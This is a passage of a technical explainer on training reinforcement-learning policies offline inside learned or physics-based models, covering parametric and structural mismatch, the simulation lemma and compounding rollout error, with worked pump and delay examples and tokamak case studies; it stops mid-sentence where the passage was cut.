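# Training policies offline from an uncertain model, and how they fare when the real environment differs

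## Training a policy inside a model

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program learns to make sequences of decisions by trial and error. The program acts, its environment changes, and it receives a number called the reward. Over many rounds, it learns to act in ways that increase its total reward. The rule it learns, which chooses an action from the current observation or from the history of observations so far, is called a policy. Trial and error is easy in a video game, but in a fusion reactor or a chemical plant it is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, so engineers often train the policy in a computer model of the environment. In offline training, the policy has no contact with its target environment, the real or test environment where it will finally run, until training is over. No model matches its target everywhere, and a policy that does well in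 the model may do worse, sometimes much worse, in the target.

### A decision problem small enough to solve by hand

The standard description of such a problem is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If the policy observes only part of the state, because a sensor is noisy or missing, the process is partially observable. Using past observations as well as the latest one then helps the policy.

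In a simple example, a pump is either sound or worn out, and each hour the operator runs it slow or fast. Running a sound pump slow earns a reward of 1 and leaves it sound. Running it fast earns 2 but has a 50% chance of wearing it out, and a worn-out pump earns nothing from then on. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

The return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by γ for every step of delay. A policy's value function V(s) is its average return starting from state s. Under the policy "always slow", a sound pump has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Under "always fast", the pump yields 2 now and has a ½ chance of surviving the step, so V = 2 + 0.9 × ½ × V, which gives V ≈ 3.6.

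With only two simple policies, a comparison settles the matter. Larger problems need Bellman's equation, which holds for the best achievable values and which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives in this form:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · E V(s′) ]

Here E V(s′) is the average value of the next state. The value of a state is the reward for the best action plus the discounted average value of the state that follows. The equation also works as an update rule. We guess the values, compute the right-hand side, replace the guess with the result, and repeat. Suppose we start with a guess of 0 for the sound pump. The first update gives 2 and the second gives 2.9, both with "fast" as the better action. The third gives 3.61, and "slow" is now better because the expected loss from losing a working pump exceeds the extra reward for running it fast. Each later update closes a tenth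 of the remaining distance to 10.

This calculation needs the probabilities. A learner without them can use samples instead. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, it moves its estimate of V(s) a little towards r + γV(s′). Algorithms for large problems replace the table of values with a neural network or adjust the policy directly, but they all need samples that contain a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The calculation is the same whether the samples come from a real pump or a program that simulates one.

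### Two ways to get the model

One way to train a policy offline is to fit a dynamics model to logged data. A dynamics model predicts the next state, and often the reward, from the current state and action. When it runs forward on its own predictions, it becomes a learned simulator, also called a world model. The usual method, as described in *In-Distribution Imagination for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is to fit several neural networks to a fixed set of recorded trajectories. Each network outputs a bell-shaped distribution over the next state, and the policy learns from trajectories that the networks generate. This method depends on coverage, meaning how well the log includes the states and actions that the new policy would visit.

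The other way is to write a simulator from known physics, state which of its parameters are uncertain, and train inside that. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this practice, lists friction, aerodynamics, mass and inertia among the quantities that are hard to measure and can drift over time. But a modern simulator can run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors, and policies trained this way have beaten human champions at drone racing. An engineer simulating the pump might put the chance of wear in a fast hour between 5% and 50%. Running fast is worth 13.8 at 5% and 3.6 at 50%, and it beats running slow only if the chance is below one in nine. The engineer then has to decide whether to plan for the worst value in the range, train on random draws from the range, or leave the policy to infer the value in use.

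Fusion researchers have trained policies both in physics simulators and in models learned from data to control tokamaks, ring-shaped vessels that confine hot plasma with magnetic fields. Physicists understand the plasma's shape and position well enough to simulate them, and policies trained in simulators have run on the TCV tokamak in Switzerland without further adaptation, according to *From Forecasting to Feedback* (2026), a study of learned tokamak models. The plasma's rotation, which differs from core to edge, is harder to simulate accurately. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026) therefore fitted 25 networks to records of about 18,000 past experiments on the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego, each roughly four seconds long. They trained a policy using only those networks, then gave it control of the particle beams,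 microwave heating and gas supply in a real experiment.

### The training loop

Whichever way the model came about, training inside it follows much the same steps.

1. Obtain the model, by fitting or by writing it, and hold it fixed.
2. Choose a starting state, either from the log or from a distribution of plausible starts.
3. Let the policy choose an action, compute the next state and reward with the model, and repeat. The resulting sequence is a rollout, and its length is the horizon.
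4. Update the policy so that actions which led to higher returns become more likely.
5. Go back to step 2 until the return stops improving, then deploy the policy in the target environment.

Variants differ mostly in steps 2 to 4. In the tokamak work, each rollout imitates a whole experiment, and one of the 25 networks, chosen at random, generates all of it. The algorithm in *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) limits the length of the rollouts and, before each update, mixes their steps with real steps from the log in a set ratio. In a written simulator with uncertain parameters, the engineer may also draw new parameter values for each rollout.

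Researchers train policies inside a model because training on the real system can be expensive, wear out the hardware or be dangerous. Sonker and colleagues describe direct testing on the tokamak as prohibitively expensive, so they also compared their candidate policies inside the learned networks. Wear matters more for delicate hardware, such as a soft silicone arm. In *Accelerated Reinforcement Learning for Soft Robotics*, Kaundinya, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for such an arm in three hours inside a model, and extrapolate that the same training on the arm itself would take three years.

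### What offline training gives up

In online model-based learning, the program alternates between improving the model and improving the policy, and it uses the half-trained policy to decide which data to collect next. The pump example illustrates the advantage. Suppose the log contains two hundred slow hours and three fast ones, and the pump did not wear in any of the fast hours. (If the true chance of wear is one half, this happens one time in eight.) A model that copies the frequencies in the log gives running fast a zero chance of causing wear. In that model, running fast forever is worth 20, twice as much as running slow, so training settles on running fast.

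An online learner would now run the pump fast. If the pump wore out in the first hour, the count would become one in four, the value of running fast in the revised model would fall to about 6.2, and the next round of training would switch to "slow". The learner would lose a pump but correct its error, because the policy goes where the model is too optimistic and collects data there. The offline learner loses no pump during training, but it never gets that fourth row of data, so it deploys the policy that runs fast. That policy collects 3.6 on average, while the cautious operators who produced the log were getting nearly 10.

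Online learning has problems besides its cost. Kaundinya and colleagues point out that when the model and policy change together on the hardware, it is unclear which one caused an error. They add that the resulting policies tend to suit one task and need more hardware time for the next. Still, the main thing offline training lacks is correction from fresh data, and most offline methods try to make up for that.

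### Ignorance and chance

The pump's future is uncertain for two reasons. The first is randomness in the environment, called aleatoric uncertainty, which no amount of data removes. Even someone who knew that the chance of wear was exactly one half could not predict whether the next fast hour would cause wear. The second is lack of data, which causes epistemic uncertainty. Without enough data, we don't know whether the chance of wear is 5% or 50%, but a few hundred fast hours would remove nearly all of this uncertainty.

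Bellman's equation already accounts for randomness by averaging over next states according to their known probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty needs different treatment because it marks where the model's predictions may be wrong, without giving such probabilities.

Learned models commonly estimate both randomness and epistemic uncertainty. Sonker and colleagues fitted each of their 25 tokamak networks to a different resample of the log, and each network predicts a mean and a variance for the next state. They use the variance to measure randomness and the disagreement among the networks to measure epistemic uncertainty. Disagreement can underestimate epistemic uncertainty when data are few. In the pump example, any resample that includes fast hours includes only fast hours without wear, so the models fitted to those resamples all agree that the chance of wear is zero, even though that estimate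 is badly wrong.

More data of the same kind will not fix every error either. If a pump's wear depended on its age but the model did not include age, no value of the model's single probability would be right.

### The score inside and the score outside

Aljalbout and colleagues define the performance gap of a policy π as |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, the absolute difference between its expected return in simulation and in reality. For the fast pump policy, in the model that the three lucky hours produced, the gap is 20 − 3.6, or 16.4. For the slow policy it is zero, since the log covers slow running well. A small gap does not by itself make a policy good, since a policy that kept the pump switched off would earn nothing in either place and have no gap at all. The goal is a high return in reality, but training inside the model can only compare simulated returns.

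The faulty pump model reproduces every hour of its log, so accuracy on past data offers only limited reassurance. *From Forecasting to Feedback* warns that a tokamak model may likewise predict archived experiments accurately and still be unreliable for optimising a policy, because the new policy changes which states and actions come up.

Researchers mostly study the question on public benchmarks. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) supplies fixed logs, typically of a million steps, from simulated robots, mazes and traffic, along with the simulators, which researchers use only to score the finished policy. *NeoRL* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2021) supplies smaller logs, collected by more cautious policies, from simulations of robots, industrial plants, share trading and building energy use. It also includes separate test data for checking a policy before deployment.

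D4RL scores are scaled so that a random policy's return is 0 and an expert's is 100. In *Minari* (2026), Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues still describe D4RL as the default benchmark for offline learning, though they have regenerated its datasets because the original software is no longer maintained. NeoRL2, the successor to NeoRL, includes time delays and outside disturbances. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) uses it alongside other tests. In all of these benchmarks, the "real" environment is itself a simulator. Fu and colleagues chose this as a compromise, since tests on physical systems are hard to standardise and share. A high D4RL score is therefore evidence that a policy trained on logged data works in the simulator that produced the data, which is a simpler transfer than from a simulator to a physical machine.

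Evidence from real machines is scarcer and harder to interpret. The plasma-rotation policy tracked its targets well in the learned networks. On DIII-D it responded sensibly when the targets changed but kept a steady offset from them. Sonker and colleagues attribute the offset mainly to the live controller receiving noisier estimates than the smooth post-experiment reconstructions the networks had learned from. In a follow-up, *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control* (2026), Sonker, Hu and colleagues simulated the live signals during training. The new policy had a better average return than four alternatives in two different learned simulators. It then ran in two real experiments, with a typical error of 27 km/s against an average rotation target of 139 km/s, and of 0.72 keV against an average electron-temperature target of 1.40 keV. Machine time was short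 and none of the alternatives ran, so nobody knows whether the ranking from the simulators would have held on the tokamak.

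## Parametric and structural uncertainty

An engineer's model of a pump may use the wrong value for the chance of wear, which is a parametric error. It may also have the wrong form, for example by leaving out the pump's age when wear depends on it, which is a structural error.

### Inside the family or outside it

A model with adjustable parameters θ is a family of models, one for each value of θ. Let Θ be the set of values the engineer allows, P_θ(s′ | s, a) the dynamics with parameters θ, and P* the dynamics of the target environment.

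The uncertainty is parametric if P* = P_θ for some θ in Θ and we don't know which. There is a structural mismatch if no θ in Θ gives P_θ = P*, so that every member of the family gives wrong probabilities for some state and action. Statisticians call the family well-specified if it contains P* and misspecified if it doesn't. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2015) studies the misspecified case with a Bayesian agent whose prior covers a set of transition functions that excludes the true one, so updating can never lead the agent to it.

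Both definitions depend on what the engineer chose to put in the family. If the range for the chance of pump wear stops at 50% and the true chance is 60%, the true value is outside the range, but widening the range fixes that. Other mismatches are harder to fix. In their survey of robot simulators, Aljalbout and colleagues list wrong parameter values separately from wrong modelling. Most simulators treat a robot's links as perfectly rigid, while real links bend under load, and no value for mass or friction makes a rigid link bend. Simulators also rarely include the battery, although a drop in its voltage immediately lowers the torque the motors can deliver.

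### A one-step delay

Consider a system whose state x is its distance from a target position, and whose action u is a push. The engineer's model is

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + b u(t), with b near 1.

Without any push, the error x grows by 20% per step. If b is 1, the policy u = −1.2x brings the error to zero in one step. If b is really 0.8 or 1.2, the same policy cuts the error to 24% of its size at each step. Almost nothing is left after a few steps, so a 20% mistake in b does little harm.

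Now suppose that each push takes one step to act, so the real system is

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + b u(t−1).

No value of b in the model reproduces the one-step delay, because the model assumes that each push affects the very next state. With b = 1 and the policy u = −1.2x, the real system follows x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − 1.2x(t−1). Each push corrects the error from one step earlier, so the system overshoots. Starting from x = 1 with no earlier push, the error runs 1, 1.2, 0.24, −1.15, −1.67, −0.62, 1.26, 2.26.

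To find the growth rate, we try x(t) = zᵗ, which requires z² − 1.2z + 1.2 = 0. The roots are complex conjugates with product 1.2, so each has size √1.2, about 1.095, and the oscillation grows by about 9.5% per step. For a general policy u = −kx, the equation is z² − 1.2z + k = 0. The policy is stable only if both roots are smaller than 1 in size, which requires a gain k strictly between 0.2 and 1. In the model, which has no delay, any gain between 0.2 and 2.2 is stable. The model's best gain, 1.2, is therefore unstable in the real environment, while a smaller gain such as 0.36 is stable in both.

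### The best-fitting wrong model

The engineer will probably estimate b from logged data. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the data most probable. If the true distribution g is outside the model family, no parameter value is correct. Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) give the standard result that, as the number of independent samples grows, the estimate still converges to the family member f with the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from f to g, provided that there is only one such member and some regularity conditions hold. This divergence is the average of log(g/f) over samples from g, and it is zero only when f and g are the same.

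The steps of a logged trajectory are not independent, since each state depends on the last. The econometrician Halbert White extended the theory to dependent data. In a review of White's monograph, the statistician Cosma Shalizi describes the goal as convergence to the best approximation to the truth.

For a dynamics model, the best approximation minimises an average over the log:

θ(ν) = the θ that minimises E over (s, a) from ν of KL( P*(· | s, a) ‖ P_θ(· | s, a) )

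Here ν is the distribution of states and actions in the log. If the family contains P*, the true θ makes the divergence zero at every state and action, so ν makes no difference as long as the log is varied enough to identify θ. If the family doesn't contain P*, a θ that fits well in one region fits badly in another, and ν determines how much each region counts. *Models as Approximations II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) defines a fitted quantity as well-specified if it stays the same wherever in the input space the observations come from.

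O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, gives a one-parameter example in which a machine turns effort x into work. The ideal output is 0.65x, but friction reduces it to 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x). Fitting a straight line through the origin with unlimited data gives a slope of 0.605 if the efforts range from 0.1 to 2, 0.565 if they range up to 4, and 0.529 if they range from 2 to 6. With 91 observations from the last range, the estimate is 0.528 with a standard deviation of 0.007, about 17 standard deviations from the true 0.65, and more data only make the wrong value look more certain. The mismatch can also be hard to notice. Almost any curve looks straight over a short stretch, so, as *Models as Approximations I* (2014) points out, a model is more likely to appear well-specified when its inputs cover a narrow range.

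In the delay example, suppose the engineer knows the 1.2 and fits only b, by least squares. Subtracting 1.2x(t) from x(t+1) leaves b u(t−1) plus noise, and the engineer regresses this on u(t). For actions that average zero, the fitted value is

b × (average of u(t) u(t−1)) / (average of u(t)²),

which is the true b times the lag-one correlation of the actions, a measure of how closely each action resembles the one before. If operators change their pushes slowly, the correlation is close to 1, the fit returns nearly the true b, and the delay is very hard to see.

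Suppose, for example, that the true b is 1, a random disturbance with variance 1 hits the system at every step, and careful operators run it with u = −0.36x. Their actions then have a lag-one correlation of 1.2/1.36, so the fitted b is 0.88. The fitted model explains 78% of the variance of the next state, and a perfect model would explain 81%. An engineer who expected b to be near 1 would see little reason to worry. The table compares the average x² that the fitted model predicts for three policies, counting its leftover error as noise, with the average on the real system.

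| Policy | Average x² in the fitted model | Average x² on the real system |
|---|---|---|
| u = −0.36x (the operators') | 5.19 | 5.19 |
| u = −0.6x | 2.09 | 3.57 |
| u = −1.36x (the best in the fitted model) | 1.15 | grows without limit |

The model is exact for the policy that produced the log and becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from it. Training settles on a gain of 1.2/0.88 = 1.36, which is worse than the 1.2 that the engineer would have used without any data. Choppier logs don't help, since at a correlation of 0.5 the fitted b is 0.5 and the gain is 2.4. At a correlation of zero, the model predicts that pushing does nothing, which would at least alert the engineer to a problem.

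Based on their definition, Buja and colleagues propose fitting the same parameter several times, giving more weight to a different region of the inputs each time, and checking whether the estimate changes. In their data on homelessness in Los Angeles census tracts, the coefficient on the percentage of minority residents is negative where that percentage is low and positive where it is high, so a single coefficient for the whole city describes neither group of tracts. This check would reveal the friction in O'Hagan's machine but miss the delay. If the disturbances are Gaussian, refitting b on only the large pushes, or only the small ones, gives 0.88 every time, because the missing input u(t−1) has the same relation to u(t) throughout the log. To detect the delay, the engineer would have to compare periods when the operators worked differently, or test the previous action as an input.

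### Cases near the boundary

Once someone suspects a delay, they can redefine the state to include the previous action and fit a larger family,

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + b₀ u(t) + b₁ u(t−1).

Setting b₁ = 0 gives the immediate response and setting b₀ = 0 gives the delayed one, so the structural mismatch has become parametric uncertainty. A policy that uses the larger state, u(t) = −1.44x(t) − 1.2u(t−1), brings the real system to zero in two steps when there are no disturbances. With disturbances, it keeps the average of x² at 2.44, less than half of what the operators achieved. But the logged actions change smoothly, which makes the two coefficients hard to tell apart. When successive actions have a correlation of 0.88, each coefficient's estimate has about 4.5 times the variance it would have if they were uncorrelated, and at 0.95 the factor is about 10. The engineer needs more data or more varied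 actions to separate the coefficients, and also had to think of the delay to include it in the model.

Some parameters differ between machines but aren't recorded. Suppose the log pools records from many machines, half with b = 0.8 and half with b = 1.2, without identifying which machine each came from. A family with one shared b doesn't contain the truth, and the pooled fit gives about 1, which is wrong for every machine. A family that draws b once at the start of each rollout does contain it. The hidden b is then a part of the state that never changes, and a policy that uses its history can infer it. Drawing a new b at every step can give the same one-step predictions, but over a long rollout the errors partly cancel, while a real machine with b = 0.8 is weak at every step. If b drifts, as it would with wear, the family also needs a rule for the drift, which can itself be wrong. Aljalbout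 and colleagues note that a battery's voltage depends on its load, temperature, age and past use, so a drift rule based on time alone would leave a mismatch.

A flexible neural network doesn't avoid the problem, even though with enough units it can approximate almost any function of its inputs, because the delayed system's next state is not a function of x(t) and u(t) alone. A network that receives only those two learns the average next state given x(t) and u(t) in the log, and that average includes whatever the operators' habits imply about the missing push. More data brings the network closer to this average but doesn't improve its predictions for a policy with other habits. An ensemble of separately trained networks doesn't help either, because as the log grows they all converge to the same wrong function and their disagreement falls towards zero. The number of parameters therefore doesn't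 determine whether a mismatch is structural. In their survey *World Models* (2026), Zidan, Pan and colleagues write that when observations don't reveal the whole state, the model must infer it from the history of observations and actions. This works for the delay because the history contains the missing push, but it can't recover anything that left no trace in the history.

People are the hardest part of an environment to model, because they can change their behaviour in response to the policy. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument in 1976 against the statistical models that governments used to compare policies, and it is now known as the Lucas critique. Past data might show that unemployment falls when inflation rises. But that relation depends on wages, which firms and workers set according to the inflation they expect. If a government adopts a policy of higher inflation to lower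 unemployment, people come to expect it, and the relation in the old data no longer holds.

The dynamics depend on the policy π as well as on the state and action, so P* should be written P*_π. A model can match the dynamics under the old policy perfectly, and pass every test on held-out parts of a log gathered under that policy, but still be wrong under a new one. If people respond only to what the controller has recently done to them, adding recent actions to the state solves the problem, as it did for the delay. If they respond to a rule they have read about or guessed, the recorded actions don't contain the necessary information. Following Lucas, economists modeled people's goals and expectations, hoping that the parameters describing them stay fixed when the policy changes. That makes the uncertainty parametric only if the account of how people decide is right. Robot simulators are usually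 far from that. Aljalbout and colleagues report that they typically represent humans as simple agents with preset movements and basic reactions, and that a policy can exploit the wrong assumptions.

### Adding a term for the discrepancy

Engineers who know that their simulator is wrong can include the error in the statistics. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed the standard way of doing so, and tried it on measurements from a release of radiation at Tomsk in Russia. Each observation z at input x is

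z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

where η is the simulator's output, ε is measurement noise, and δ is the model discrepancy, an unknown function that stands for whatever the simulator gets wrong even at its best parameters. They give δ a Gaussian process prior, which is a probability distribution over smooth curves, and estimate θ and δ together.

In O'Hagan's machine example, this correction makes predictions reliable within the range of the data, and they improve as data accumulate. The estimate of the slope becomes much less certain, which is better than a precise but wrong estimate, but it still misses 0.65. This is because θ and δ are not separately identifiable. For any value of θ, some curve δ makes up the difference exactly, so the pairs can't be told apart even with unlimited data. Similarly, *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (2017) cites examples where the method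 gives unreasonable parameter values, and proves that its predictions nonetheless converge to the physical response.

Beyond the range of the data, nothing informs the discrepancy δ, so the prediction relies on the simulator. If the machine has been observed only up to an effort of 4, more observations in that range don't improve the prediction at 6. Prior knowledge can help. O'Hagan adds what a physicist would expect of friction, that the loss is zero at zero effort and grows with effort. *Learning about Physical Parameters* (Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan, 2014) found that estimates recovered the true physical value only when the prior for the discrepancy was realistic in this way.

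A policy trained in the corrected model usually needs predictions outside the range of the log, where the correction is weakest. The choice of inputs to δ also matters. In the delay example, a discrepancy that depends on x(t) and u(t) can account for the difference between b = 1 and the fitted 0.88, and training in the corrected model then produces the same unstable gain. A discrepancy that also depends on u(t−1) could represent the delay exactly. The same choice of inputs arises in building residual models, which learn a correction to a physical simulator.

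### Agnostic system identification

In control engineering, system identification means building a model from observations. Its classical guarantees assume that the real system belongs to the chosen class of models. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) drops that assumption, hence "agnostic". It first analyses the plain offline procedure, called Batch, which samples states and actions from an exploration distribution ν, fits the best model in the class, and computes the best policy in that model.

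With unlimited data, the remaining error is the smallest average prediction error that any model in the class achieves on ν. The loss of performance can be as large as this error multiplied by a constant that depends on the discount factor and by a mismatch factor. For a given policy, the mismatch is the largest ratio between how often the policy visits a state and action and how often ν does. The factor averages this ratio for the learned policy and the policy it is compared with. The comparison policy's part is unavoidable, since a learner can't compete with a policy that operates where there are no data. The learned policy's part is the main weakness of Batch. It can be arbitrarily large, and training tends to make it large, because the policy learns to visit thinly sampled regions where the model underestimates costs.

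One remedy is to keep collecting data from the real system. In each round, half the new data come from the exploration distribution ν and half from running the current policy, and the next model is fitted to all the data collected so far. The guarantee then no longer depends on how well ν covers the states and actions the learned policy visits. Either the procedure finds a good policy, or no model in the class has a low error on the accumulated data, in which case the engineer needs a better model class.

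Ross and Bagnell tested both methods on a simulated helicopter with a 21-dimensional state. In one task the helicopter had to hover while its controls acted one step late, a delay that their linear model of the current state could not represent. The iterative method learned to hover well from each of three exploration distributions, while Batch did so from only one. This suggests that a model class that cannot represent a delay may still be good enough if the data come from the states the policy visits. However, only Batch is offline, since the iterative method needs the real system in every round.

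Collecting new data doesn't always correct the errors caused by a wrong model class. In the delay example, suppose a learner refits b each time using only data from its latest policy. A stable policy with gain k produces actions with a lag-one correlation of 1.2/(1 + k), so the next gain is 1 + k, which is always unstable. In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014), Esponda and Pouzo study the resting points of such loops, where a strategy is optimal given a belief and that belief is the best fit to the data the strategy generates. This learner has no such resting point, so the engineer must change the model. Offline training avoids the loop only because it stops after the first fit.

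### When the model is right only where the policy goes

The fitted delay model was accurate for the operators' policy and wrong elsewhere. *Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Local Misspecification* (Dong, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, 2022) proves a guarantee that uses such partial accuracy. It defines a policy's local misspecification as the average error, over the states and actions that the policy visits, of the model in the class that best matches the real dynamics there. The method scores every pair of a policy and a model by taking the policy's value in the model and subtracting two penalties. One is for errors on the logged data, reweighted to resemble the policy's visits, and the other is for visits that the log hardly covers. The method returns the policy from the pair with the highest score.

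For the returned policy to be close to a good policy π, some model in the class must be accurate where π goes, and the log must cover most of those places. The method also needs a good estimate of how the log distributes its states and actions, a family of value functions that can approximate the true one where the returned policy goes, and enough data. At γ = 0.9, the penalty for local misspecification is 600 times the average mismatch, in units of the largest possible value, so the guarantee is empty unless the mismatch is below about one part in 600. The engineer can't simply check this, because Dong and colleagues leave the estimation of these local errors to future work. The theory also assumes that the recorded state is complete, so it covers the delay only if the state includes the previous action, even if the models ignore that action.

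Dong and colleagues also show why fitting one model first and planning afterwards can be a mistake. In their example, the first action leads to one of d rooms, and in room i only action i reaches a rewarding state. Each model must use the same parameters for every room, so it treats the rooms as identical. A policy planned in any single model therefore chooses a room at random and, with ten actions and γ = 0.9, earns on average a tenth of the best possible return, even with unlimited data from every room. Yet for each room, some model correctly predicts the effect of the action that reaches the rewarding state, so a search over pairs of model and policy finds the best policy.

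Their experiments are less decisive. For each of five D4RL datasets from two simulated robots, they trained policies in five separate models and used their rule to choose among the five. This gave a higher average return on every dataset than MOPO, a standard method that trains on all the models together, but the results varied so much across five random seeds that the ranges mostly overlap.

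## How model error becomes lost return

The simulation lemma is the standard result linking a dynamics model's errors in predicting the next state to return, the quantity the engineer cares about. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in 2002 in work on exploration. For a fixed policy, it bounds the difference between the return in the model and the return on the real system.

### The simulation lemma

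Suppose the rewards lie between 0 and 1 and only the model's transition probabilities are wrong. Let V(s) be the policy's value on the real system and V̂(s) its value in the model. Neither can exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). The lemma uses total variation to measure the error in the probabilities. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event, so an error of ε means that the model misplaces a share ε of the probability. Assume that the error is at most ε in every state.

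Let P and P̂ be the real and modelled next-state probabilities when the policy chooses the actions. Bellman's equation for a fixed policy gives

V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s) V(s′)

V̂(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s) V̂(s′)

When we subtract the second line from the first, the rewards cancel. Adding and subtracting γ Σ P̂(s′ | s) V(s′) then splits the difference into two parts:

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ [P(s′ | s) − P̂(s′ | s)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

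The first sum is the effect of one wrong prediction. Misplaced probability does the most harm when it moves from the best state to the worst. Their values differ by at most 1/(1 − γ), so this sum is at most ε/(1 − γ). The second sum carries the effect of all later errors. It is an average of value differences, so it can't exceed D, the largest difference in any state. Therefore

D ≤ γε/(1 − γ) + γD, which rearranges to D ≤ γε/(1 − γ)².

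One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because the model can err at every step, and the other because each error can affect all the rewards that follow.

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 99. The largest possible return is 100, so the bound guarantees almost nothing about the return, even when the model is 99% right at every step.

The true worst case is milder. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the real and modelled distributions over states still overlap by at least (1 − ε)ᵗ after t steps, which gives the exact limit 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)). For γ = 0.99, the two formulas compare as follows.

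| Error per step, ε | Simulation lemma | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |

The lemma's bound is too high because its derivation lets the model misplace another share ε of the probability at every step, even when most of it is already misplaced. Lobel and Parr's example, which reaches the exact limit, is in effect the pump run slow for a reward of 1 per hour. The real pump never wears out, but in the model it has a chance ε of wearing out each hour, after which it earns nothing. At ε = 0.01, the pump's value is 50.3 in the model instead of the true 100. The lemma is therefore nearly exact when ε is well below 1 − γ and every error leads to a state from which the policy can't recover.

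The lemma's bound is far too loose when the policy does recover. Take the control system x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + b u(t), without the delay, with a random disturbance of variance 1 and the policy u = −1.2x. Suppose b is 1 in the model and 0.8 in reality. At x = 1 the model's prediction is off by 0.24 on average, a total-variation error of about 0.1, and the error is larger further out. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the lemma's bound on the loss is at least 990, although the largest possible loss is 100. But the average of x² is 1 in the model and only 1.06 on the real system, because the policy corrects most of each error in the state on the next step.

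An exact version of the lemma accounts for this. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, states it without the worst-case steps. In the notation used here, it is

V̂(s₀) − V(s₀) = γ/(1 − γ) × average over (s, a) from d_π of [ E_P̂ V̂(s′) − E_P* V̂(s′) ]

Here d_π(s, a) is the policy's occupancy, the share of its discounted time on the real system spent taking action a in state s. Errors at state-action pairs the policy never visits and errors that swap one state for another of equal value have no effect, and errors of opposite sign cancel.

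The pump model fitted to three lucky hours illustrates the formula. The real pump soon wears out under the policy "always fast", so the policy spends 18% of its discounted time on a sound pump. At each of those steps, the model predicts a next state worth 20, but the real next state is worth 10 on average by the model's own values. The gap in return is therefore 9 × 0.18 × 10, or about 16.4, matching the earlier difference between 20 and 3.6.

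### Compounding error and the length of a rollout

A learned simulator takes its own predictions as input, so an error at one step carries into the next. Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, call the resulting growth of small one-step errors the compounding-error problem.

How fast errors grow depends on the system and on the policy. In the control system, if the pushes are fixed in advance, an error of 0.01 in x grows by 20% a step, so it is 38 times as large after 20 steps. If the policy reacts to the state with u = −1.2x, the same error almost vanishes within a few steps, even if b is 0.8.

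Jiang argues that the theory doesn't support the common view among practitioners that compounding error is a special weakness of learned models. The lemma's extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) is the least one can hope for in general from one-step data, and many methods that learn values without a model do no better. He suspects that the problem lies in the one-step error itself. Many deep-learning models output a single predicted next state and minimise its squared distance from the real one. If the real dynamics are deterministic, even a slightly wrong prediction has a total-variation error of 1, the maximum, because the predicted state never occurs. The lemma then gives no useful bound. Jiang cites work in which models trained on raw pixels generated configurations that the real system could never produce, and errors often accumulated badly.

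Squared error is a sound training loss for the model when the value function is smooth. If the values of two states at distance d differ by at most L × d, a prediction that misses the true next state by d changes the estimated value by at most L × d at that step. Linear control problems with quadratic costs have smooth value functions. A legged robot's value function is not smooth near a fall, because a small error in predicted tilt can determine whether the model predicts a long episode or an immediate end.

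Asadi and colleagues propose a model that predicts the outcome of a whole sequence of actions at once, so that it doesn't have to take its own predictions as input. The more common response is to keep rollouts short. The best-known analysis of this approach is *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019), which introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO). MBPO is an online method that starts each rollout from a state recorded on the real system and runs the current policy in the model for only k steps.

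Two errors compete in the choice of k. The recorded states come from an older policy, so a very short rollout trains the new policy on states that it may no longer visit. A long rollout reaches the new policy's states but accumulates model error. Let ε_π be the largest total-variation distance between the two policies' choices of action, and ε_m the model's error under the older policy. With rewards of at most 1, the first bound that Janner and colleagues prove says that the real return falls short of the return in this scheme by at most

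2 × [ γᵏ⁺¹ε_π/(1 − γ)² + (γᵏ + 2)ε_π/(1 − γ) + k(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ) ]

Making the rollout one step longer reduces the first two terms by at most ε_π/(1 − γ) in total and raises the third by (ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ). The increase is always larger than the reduction, so the bound is best at k = 0, where the model isn't used at all.

Janner and colleagues blame the term ε_m + 2ε_π, which assumes that the model generalises as badly as possible when the policy changes. They trained models on one policy's data and tested them on the policies that came later. The error did rise as the policy moved away, but it rose more slowly when the model had more data. If ε_m′ is the error measured under the new policy, the bound simplifies to

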